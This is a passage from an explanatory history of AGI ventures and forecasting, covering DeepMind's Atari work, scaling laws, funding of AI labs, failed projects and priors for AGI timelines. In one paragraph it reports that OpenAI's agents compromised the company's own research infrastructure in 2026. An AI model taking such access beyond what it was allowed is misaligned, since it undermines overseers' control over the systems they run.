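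Legg has since put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defines this as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and he expects full AGI three to six years later. His date has barely moved, though it should now be in the 2040s if forecasters always put AGI 15 to 25 years away. "Minimal" AGI is, however, an easier target to reach.

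### Forty-nine games

In 2007 Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Goertzel had used a similar definition at Webmind, but had no test for it. DeepMind tested its programs on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Each game is a small environment with a score. DeepMind had designed none of the games, and other researchers had already released them as a public test for AI programs.

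DeepMind published its main result in the journal *Nature* in February 2015. The program, called a deep Q-network, received the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick moves, but not the rules of the game. It learned to estimate how many points each move would eventually bring.

1. A neural network takes the last four screens as input and gives a value to every possible move.

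2. The program usually makes the move with the highest value. Now and then it makes a random one, because otherwise it would never discover better moves.

3. Suppose the network valued the chosen move at 2.0 points. The move breaks a brick and earns one point, and the network values the best move on the next screen at 3.0. A better estimate for the first move is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. The 0.99 makes later points count slightly less than immediate ones.

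4. Back-propagation adjusts the network's connections so that its next estimate for that move is a little closer to 3.97.

5. The program also stores the episode and keeps learning from old episodes in random order, so that the last few seconds of play don't dominate.

It repeated this for about 38 days' worth of play on each of 49 games, with the same network design and settings. It beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the games, and on 29 it scored more than three-quarters of what a professional games tester scored. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before earning any points.

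The result was less general than it may sound, because DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each of the 49 games. The networks all used the same method, but none could play another's game. The team had also chosen the method's settings by trying them on five of the games. The human tester practiced for about two hours per game, compared with 38 days of play for each network.

Still, DeepMind's Atari program differed from the earlier demonstrations. The General Problem Solver also applied one method to several subjects, but its inventors had to write a new table of differences and rules for each. DeepMind's program learned Breakout without being given the rules. The team published its failures along with its successes and released the code, so outsiders could check the claim, which they could not do with Cyc.

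DeepMind went on to beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 and to predict the shapes of proteins. In 2020 a later program beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. None of these systems could do ordinary language tasks such as writing a letter. The first systems that could do a wide range of tasks were language models, which learned from text. Reinforcement learning became important to them later, when developers used it to train them to reason through long problems.

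### What OpenAI expected from compute

OpenAI's founders gave no date for AGI, writing in their 2015 announcement that the field's "surprising history" made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. OpenAI's firmest early statements were about compute. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. They thought it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day.

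Like Markram's, this curve measured inputs. It showed that developers were putting more into their systems, but not what they got in return. Amodei's colleagues set out to measure the return.

### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, or connection strengths. They scored each model by its loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

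The loss fell along a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given amount always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. With the compute well divided between model and data, the formula was

L = (310,000,000 / C)^0.05

where L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.

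For a training run of 100 petaflop-days, dividing 310 million by 100 gives 3.1 million, and raising that to the power 0.05 gives a loss of 2.11. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 12 per cent. The next table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger run.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
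|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, so halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much compute. These are poor returns, but a company could now train small models cheaply, extrapolate from their results and estimate how well an expensive model would predict text before paying for it. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the network's internal shape, such as its depth, mattered little.

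Kaplan and colleagues also advised that for every tenfold increase in compute, developers should make the model about five times as large and use only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the study. Its loss was close to the study's extended trend line, a kind of curve that Lenat's team never had for Cyc.

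Kaplan and colleagues expected the line to bend eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach zero loss. Their equations also became inconsistent with one another at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, though they could estimate that point only to within a factor of ten. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a minimum loss to the formula and treats the law as a fit to data over a limited range, not a universal theorem.

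In 2022, DeepMind found a more practical error in the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on much more text outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model for the same compute. Developers then began to increase data about as fast as model size. They could still predict the loss, using better constants.

The law also did not predict what a model with a given loss would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability. GPT-3 could translate and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it specifically for either. The law could forecast the next model's loss, which was enough to justify paying for that model, but it could not provide a date for AGI because no one knew what loss a human-level machine would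 have.

### Who paid

DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, according to Edge's *Shane Legg*, and press reports put the price at about £400 million. About a month before the deal, DeepMind had shown an early version of its Atari program on seven games, so Google had scores to look at, which Webmind's investors never had for its AI engine. DeepMind then lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 Alphabet forgave £1.1 billion of its debt. Few independent firms could have survived losses that large. In exchange for Google's support, the founders gave up control. They spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, which now builds Google's Gemini models.

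OpenAI began as a nonprofit with pledges of $1 billion. In March 2019 its leaders said they would need to invest billions in computing, and they created a company in which investors could earn at most 100 times their money. Microsoft put in $1 billion that July and a reported $10 billion more in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated social purpose. The original nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of it, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

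OpenAI came close to dissolving in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. The board reinstated Altman within five days. If it had refused, OpenAI might now be listed as a failed AGI venture, even though most of its staff would be using the same methods at Microsoft.

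### Inflection and Adept

Something similar did happen to two younger companies. One was Inflection, which Suleyman co-founded in 2022 after leaving Google. It raised about $1.5 billion and made a chatbot called Pi. The company said its last model from that period came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on standard tests with 40 per cent of the training compute. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the 70 or so staff, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence to the technology. The remaining company turned to selling customised chatbots to businesses.

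Adept, also founded in 2022, described its work as building general intelligence. It raised about $415 million to develop an agent that could operate ordinary software by clicking and typing as a person does. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and about two-thirds of the staff, and licensed the company's technology. Adept explained that its original plan would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money for models.

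Neither firm's method had failed. Inflection was training the same kind of language model as its larger rivals, and agents that operate software became one of the industry's main products within two years. But neither firm could keep paying for compute on its own. DeepMind had solved that problem by selling itself early, and OpenAI by finding a partner.

### The research intern

In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set two targets. The Information reported them as AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. Few ventures since Lenat's had set such a definite date for a step towards general AI.

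OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, announced that the company had met the first target on time. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Constantin's *'We now have an AI research intern'* (2026) reported that Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month.

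OpenAI set the target, defined it and measured the results, but it also published figures that limit the claim. Researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Without help, agents completed 35 per cent of such tasks in October, up from 13 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. So the intern exists if "under human direction" allows for a good deal of help. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas to pursue.

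Some coverage overstated the data. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that agents produced more than three days of research output for every human day. The underlying figure, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they produced.

OpenAI also reported discovering in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, a problem no earlier venture had to deal with. It shut down part of its training system, restored it with new restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported.

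OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and methods for keeping AI under control. OpenAI describes its progress as strong, but the September post does not specify what score would count as success.

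## Why the ventures failed: the causes compared

The table below compares DeepMind and OpenAI with the ventures that failed. The proximate causes are documented, but the underlying causes are judgements based on each system's last measured abilities.

| Venture | Promise and date | Grounds for it | Measured ability at the end | Proximate cause | Underlying cause | Later fate of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
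| First laboratories, 1956–74 | Machines able to do any human work by 1980 (Simon) | Programs that proved theorems | Short, tidy problems | British and American funding cuts | Combinatorial explosion; people had to supply the knowledge | Search beat the world chess champion |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–93 | Fast inference machine in ten years; no date for general AI | Logic programming on parallel processors | Perhaps 200 million inferences a second; specialised programs | Programme reached its last year | Fast inference did not broaden hand-written programs | Logic programming became a niche |
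| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Human-like military systems; first plan ran five years | Expert systems and better chips | Naval planner worked; vehicle was erratic | New managers moved the money | Programs broke outside narrow conditions | Neural networks took over driving and vision |
| Cyc, from 1984 | Learning by reading from the mid-1990s | AM and EURISKO had run out of knowledge | 30 million assertions; no public test of common sense | None; Cycorp still trades | Stored knowledge never made learning take off | Cycorp sells expert systems |
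| Webmind, 1997–2001 | Human-level AI by mid-2002 | A theory of mind; networks of PCs | Far too slow to teach | Investor withdrew | Nobody had shown that the parts could learn together | Novamente and OpenCog continued it |
| Singularity Institute, from 2000 | Self-improving AI by 2010 | Estimate of the brain's computing power | No working AI | Founders turned to safety | Nobody built the design | Founders abandoned it |
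| Adaptive A.I., from the early 2000s | AGI "in the foreseeable future" | A theory of learning in animals | Reported only its speed | Voss turned to customer-service calls | No reported result on its own tests | Voss went on to another AGI project |
| Novamente and OpenCog, from 2001 | Targets published in 2011 | Webmind's design | Virtual dog that learned tricks | None; still active | Same as Webmind | Developers are rewriting it |
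| Numenta, 2000s onwards | No date | A theory of the neocortex | Spotted faults in data streams | Company changed direction | Success stayed narrow | Open-source project |
| Vicarious, 2010–22 | Human-level AI, no date | Ideas from the visual cortex | Solved two-thirds of one kind of CAPTCHA | Alphabet bought it | Success stayed narrow | Alphabet used it for robotics |
| Blue Brain and Human Brain Project, 2005–24 | Simulated human brain by about 2019 | Growth of supercomputers | Pieces of rat brain, with no behaviour | Scientists' revolt; funding ended | Missing data; no test before the whole brain | Research tools and epilepsy models |
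| DeepMind, from 2010 | Human-level AI around 2025–28 (Legg) | Faster hardware and learning algorithms | Beat the human benchmark on 57 Atari games | None; Google bought it | None | Part of Google's Gemini work |
| OpenAI, from 2015 | Research intern by September 2026 | Measured returns to compute | Agents did 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided | None | None | Industry standard |
| Inflection and Adept, 2022–24 | General assistants, no date | The same returns to compute | Inflection reported coming close to GPT-4 | Microsoft and Amazon hired most of the staff | Neither could keep paying for compute | Industry standard |

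No venture in the table closed because its system failed a test its founders had set in advance. The closest case is Strategic Computing, where Jack Schwartz cut the contracts for general AI software partly because he doubted the method. In the other cases, a funder, investor or buyer usually made the final decision, or the founders turned to something else. Inventors can be disappointed with a method for years, but funding ends on a particular day, so the recorded event is usually financial or political even when the problem was technical.

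The ventures may have failed because their methods were wrong, because they came too early, or because of problems with money and management. Later events help to separate these explanations. Faster computers improve a method that was tried too early, but not one that was wrong. If a venture lacked only money, someone with more funding should soon succeed with the same method.

### Was the method wrong?

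Cyc is the clearest test, because its method had four decades, steady funding and a determined leader in Doug Lenat. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus described him as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

If the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every eighteen months, it doubled 26 times between 1984 and 2023, increasing about 67 million-fold. The cost of adding an assertion to Cyc fell far less, because people still had to write or check the assertions. Wolfram, who admired the project but never managed to use Cyc, concluded that the project had at least shown the need for frameworks that go beyond logic.

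Webmind's design has had a similar but less thorough test. By about 2017, hardware had become fast enough to make up for the program's slowness, yet its successor, OpenCog, had missed its targets. However, OpenCog had little money and a lot of new software, so it was not quite the same program on a faster machine.

The symbolic methods were wrong for general intelligence but useful for narrower problems. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that in 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. EQP worked in the tradition of the Logic Theorist, and it arguably fulfilled Simon's prediction about theorems, almost thirty years late.

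Part of the difficulty was mathematical. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that AI researchers later found nearly all the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning to be NP-complete or worse. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Rules of thumb can still handle many cases, but the founders had little prospect of finding one ingenious idea that would remove the combinatorial explosion.

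### Were the ventures too early?

Hans Moravec thought that the early programs had too little computing power. He estimated the brain's computing power by starting from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs did a similar job. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.

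2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS.

3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec argued that the computing power behind a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful over those years, but AI programs didn't benefit because laboratories moved from sharing machines that cost millions to giving each researcher a workstation that cost about $10,000.

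Going from 1 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes about 27 doublings, or about 40 years at eighteen months each. The power available to AI programs began to rise again in 1990, so at that rate it would reach 100 million MIPS around 2030. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed sooner.

His hardware forecast was good. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, noted that a V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, did roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction.

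The estimate of the brain's computing power is much less certain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that anything from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion operations a second was plausible, a ten-thousandfold range. He thought it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion would be enough, but stressed that neuroscientists had reached no consensus. The next table shows how much the forecast date changes if we vary only this number.

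| Operations a second | Where the figure comes from | Doublings from 1 MIPS | Year reached, counting from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion (10^13) | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 23 | 2025 |
| 100 trillion (10^14) | Moravec | 27 | 2030 |
| 1,000 trillion (10^15) | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 30 | 2035 |
| 100,000 trillion (10^17) | Top of Carlsmith's range | 37 | 2045 |
| A billion trillion (10^21) | Carlsmith: under 10% chance that more is needed | 50 | 2065 |

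These dates are for a machine of constant price. A government could reach the same computing power sooner by spending more. Japan's billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer had passed the top of Carlsmith's range by 2020.

Moravec also revised his own estimate. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he put the gap between computers and the brain at a factor of a million and thought engineers could close it in ten years. Twenty years later he gave a gap a hundred times larger for the same 1-MIPS machines. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, objected to basing the estimate on the retina. He calculated from the connections in the cortex that a brain needs 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure.

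An estimate of the computation needed to run a mind also leaves out the computation needed to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that needs about 10 billion operations to label one photograph but took a billion times as many to train. A 1-MIPS computer would label a photograph in under three hours but would need more than 300,000 years to train the network. So even if someone had written down the right design in 1985, no one could have trained it to find out that it worked.

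John McCarthy held the opposite view. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, for which he jokingly asked for two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Robin Hanson, the economist who later defended Lenat, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that if computing power set the pace, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied that ten researchers could not do enough trial and error, and he conceded that other obstacles would matter in such an extreme case.

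Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because computer speed so obviously limited them. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster computers would not necessarily fix. Cyc supports Hanson's point, because its knowledge came from people. Neural networks later weakened his distinction between lacking speed and lacking knowledge, because a network can use computing power to learn from text.

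This is why decades of faster hardware affected the two methods so differently. Pomerleau's 1988 steering network and GPT-3 both learned by back-propagation, but GPT-3 had far more computing power and data to learn from. Neural networks were premature in the 1980s, but none of that decade's failed ventures relied on them. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers who kept working on them described their work by other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

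Hardware was not the only cause of progress, even where progress followed it closely. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance. The figure for chess was 88 per cent, and each tenfold increase in computing power added about 242 points to a program's rating. But programs and computers improved together, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from better programs.

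Thompson and colleagues also cite a result that suggests how large those gains were. A modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level. That computer ran at 100 MIPS at most, while Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's specialised chips were equivalent to 3 million MIPS. Better software therefore made up for at least a 30,000-fold difference in computing speed, or about 22 years of hardware progress. But programmers probably needed modern machines to discover and test that software.

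Self-driving vehicles are a rougher comparison. Moravec estimated that the computers on Carnegie Mellon's long road trips of the 1990s ran at about 100 million instructions a second. DARPA had thought its own vehicle would need at least 100 times as much computing power. Motorways are easier to drive on than battlefields, but Carnegie Mellon had also changed the method.

### The bitter lesson

Drawing on cases like these, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He wrote that building researchers' own knowledge into a program helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that relies on more computing overtakes the program. He named search, which tries out possibilities, and learning as two methods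 that keep improving with more computing.

His examples include a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants gave their programs knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that needed much more computing, and the statistical methods won. Methods that relied on more computing later beat those built on human knowledge in chess, Go and computer vision too.

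Sutton's rule fits Cyc and Strategic Computing well, but fits two other ventures less well. Japan's inference machine was built to search faster but didn't lead to general intelligence, perhaps because it was still too small. Even if each inference took 100 ordinary instructions, 200 million inferences a second would be 20,000 MIPS, one five-thousandth of Moravec's figure. Search also needs exact rules and a clear way to recognise success, which chess has but everyday life seldom does.

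Blue Brain could also have used any amount of computing power. But nothing in its simulation adjusted the model to do a task better, so extra power made the simulated tissue larger or more detailed. Computing power helps a method a great deal when the method can use it to correct its own mistakes.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and preparing training data. For example, people designed image-labeling networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also warned that the cost of training would exclude universities and individuals and that chips were improving more slowly. His warning about cost has held up, as Inflection and Adept found, but it was a poor guide to what the largest companies could achieve, because they kept paying.

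A later objection, made in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, is that scaling up a language model increases its dependence on human knowledge, because people have to write the text it learns from. A chess program, by contrast, can generate unlimited practice games. Sutton said in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he wondered whether systems that learn from experience would replace them. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

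This objection narrows the lesson but doesn't vindicate Cyc. Lenat's staff and people writing online both supplied human knowledge, but Lenat had to pay for each assertion, while a language model could learn from billions of sentences that people had written for other reasons.

Computing power may also matter less in the future than it did in the 2010s. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Models have become far more capable since then, but their developers have changed training methods as well as scale, so the improvement does not show whether he was right.

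### Did money or management fail first?

Inflection and Adept are the clear cases of ventures that ran short of money even though their methods worked. Other companies succeeded with the same methods within about two years. Nobody had similar success with the older ventures' methods, although several of those ventures had plenty of money.

The weakness of general problem solvers as a method seems to have mattered more than the funding cuts of the 1970s. Politics certainly played a part in the cuts. Communications of the ACM reports that Britain's research council commissioned James Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. But the field as a whole kept growing, and membership in the AI group of the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Even with the additional people, researchers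 did not go back to general problem solvers.

Poor management hurt DARPA's vehicle project and the Human Brain Project. But Blue Brain, which escaped the scientists' revolt, ran for another decade and still did not simulate a whole rat brain. Better management would probably have saved money and goodwill in Europe, but it would not have supplied the missing measurements.

How long an organisation survives is weak evidence of whether its method works. Inflection had a method that worked but lasted two years as an independent laboratory, while Cycorp has lasted about thirty years without achieving the learning that Lenat expected in the 1990s.

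## How much past failure should move a forecast

People who distrust current AGI forecasts often say that AGI has always been twenty years away. They conclude that it will still be twenty years away in 2046, and that forecasts of AGI in the 2030s deserve much less weight. Their argument relies on a claim about what past forecasters said and a guess about how much those forecasters' mistakes should count now.

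If forecasters always put AGI twenty years away, their expected date would slip by about a year every year. I. J. Good's moved from about 1979 to 1994 in the eleven years after his first guess, while Shane Legg's has hardly moved since 2009. Individual cases can't show whether such slippage is typical, so researchers have collected many old forecasts.

### The collection of old forecasts

Researchers at the Singularity Institute gathered 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

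Forecasts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts that the paper classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. The paper found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

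Armstrong and Sotala had expected AGI forecasts to be poor, because experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and AGI forecasters never do. They also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which managers can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the latter was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, because nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved. (AI helped to prove it in November 2026.) Anyone who predicts the date of AGI from hardware trends, as Henry Markram did with his simulated brain, has to show that no new idea is needed.

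The paper recommended much wider uncertainty around any AGI date. This is different from a discount because, if forecasters have no skill, their dates may be too late as well as too early.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they had taken to identify experts recorded how each person had justified the forecast. As a result, both groups included Good, Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts by the forecasters' occupations.

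| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The habit of expecting AGI in about twenty years is therefore strongest among people who work on AGI or write about the future for a living, and weaker among other AI researchers.

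AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, with 65 forecasts left after the editors removed duplicates, survey results and statements about other subjects. How far ahead people looked barely depended on when they were writing (the correlation was 0.13). This supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because most of the forecasts came from the same twenty years, which left little time for the distance to change.

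The word "always" is the weakest part of the claim that AGI has always been twenty years away. Only three forecasts in the collection date from 1971 to 1992. Muehlhauser concluded from histories of the field that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the founders' mistakes. One burst of optimism ended around 1970 and another began in the 1990s, and hardly anybody in between predicted AGI within twenty years.

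### Who got into the record

Collections of public forecasts tend to overrepresent people who expect AGI soon, because they have more reason to announce a date. At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Pierce's scepticism has held up better than Minsky's optimism, but he named no year, so a list of dated forecasts leaves him out. Claude Shannon's 1963 view that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future" is also hard to include, because it gives no date.

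Surveys reduce this problem because they also reach people with nothing exciting to say. In the AI Impacts data, AI researchers who made public statements since 2000 gave a median forecast of 2051, while those who answered one interviewer's standard questions gave a median of 2062. AGI researchers gave a median of 2033 in public and 2040 in the conference survey of 2009. AI Impacts (2015) put the typical gap at less than a decade. Respondents to the 1972 survey were also apparently more pessimistic than the six people whose public forecasts from before 1980 are in the collection, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*.

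The people who collect forecasts can also introduce bias. An early version of the dataset tended to include statements such as "AI by 2040" and ignore statements such as "no AI before 2080". Muehlhauser also points out that the searchers worked for an institute whose founder came from the same mailing lists as many of the forecasters. If they had been part of the machine-learning community, they might have found quite different forecasters.

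Lists of failed AI forecasts rarely include the ones that were too pessimistic. James Lighthill's pessimism about handwriting recognition was as wrong as Herbert Simon's prediction of when a computer would become chess champion.

These modest corrections justify adding several years to an AGI date that someone volunteered in public, and fewer to the median date from a survey.

### A formula for seventy years of failure

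Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, calculates how likely AGI is if we know only that people have tried to build it since 1956 and have not succeeded. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. The main input is the first-trial probability, *f*, the chance we would have given to success in the first year, before seeing any failures. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

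1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Setting *f* to 1/300 is like having already seen one success in 300 imaginary years of research. Seventy real years of failure lengthen the record to 370 years, still with one success, so the chance of success next year is 1 in 370. We calculate the chance for the next ten years as follows.

1. The chance that the first of these years fails is 369/370.

2. If it does fail, there are now 71 failures. The chance that the second year also fails is 370/371, and so on up to 378/379 for the tenth.

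3. When we multiply the ten fractions, nearly everything cancels and leaves 369/379, or 97.4 per cent.

4. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore about 2.6 per cent.

With no failures, the same steps give a 299/309 chance of no AGI within ten years, and so a 3.2 per cent chance of AGI. Seventy years of failure have lowered the forecast by about 0.6 percentage points.

| First-trial probability | Chance within ten years, before any failures | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
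|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Laplace's rule of succession assigns a probability of 1/2 to success on the first trial. That is absurd for AGI, because applying the rule yearly from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop would have given a 91 per cent chance of AGI by 1966. Someone who believed that forecast in 1956 should have changed their mind drastically after seventy years without AGI, but someone who thought it would probably take about three centuries should hardly be surprised.

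Past failure is therefore most useful for choosing between forecasters. Suppose that in 1956 we had given equal weight to an enthusiast with *f* = 1/2 and a cautious colleague with *f* = 1/300. The enthusiast would have given seventy straight failures a chance of 1 in 71, and the colleague 81 per cent. By now nearly all the weight should have moved to the colleague, and our combined forecast for the next ten years would have dropped from 47 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Nearly all of that drop comes from abandoning the enthusiast, so applying it to a forecaster who was never an enthusiast would count the same failures twice.

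Davidson favours values of *f* between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He based them on several reference classes, sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, he got 1/300 on cautious assumptions and 1/50 on optimistic ones. Mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. Inventions that transformed work are rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak, and choosing another reference class can change the answer.

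Davidson's formula also lets the forecaster choose how quickly to learn from failure, through a second setting he calls the number of virtual successes. The version above sets it to one. Setting it to one half makes each failure count double, which lowers the ten-year figure for *f* = 1/300 from 2.6 to about 2.2 per cent.

Giving every year the same chance of success is unrealistic, so Davidson also tried a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. That model gave a much lower chance of success in the early decades, but after about fifty years it agreed with the constant-chance model to within a factor of two, because nobody using it knows how many steps remain.

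He concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Within his framework, a sceptic who wants a very low number has to get it from *f*, by arguing that AGI always looked likely to take many centuries. (The sums also assume that nobody has built AGI yet. Anyone who agrees with Jensen Huang about GPT-6 Astra can stop counting.)

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which hundreds of thousands of people worked on AI is a much bigger trial than a year in which a few dozen did. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total years of work that researchers had done on AI. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 per cent a year, against 4.3 per cent for American research in general. Under this definition, AI gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field.

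The last seventy years contain about 175 failed trials, and the next ten will contain about 25. With *f* still at 1/300, the ten-year chance is 25 / (300 + 175 + 24), or 5 per cent. Without the failures it would be 7.7 per cent. Counting effort makes past failure lower the forecast more, because there are more failed trials, but it raises the forecast overall because there are also more future trials.

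In his last version, Davidson counted each 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion, and he assumed that spending on the largest run rose from $1 to the $4.6 million that GPT-3 cost. For 2036, he considered budgets from $100 million to $100 billion. The next table gives his central 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

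| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% increase in total research effort | 8% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 15% |

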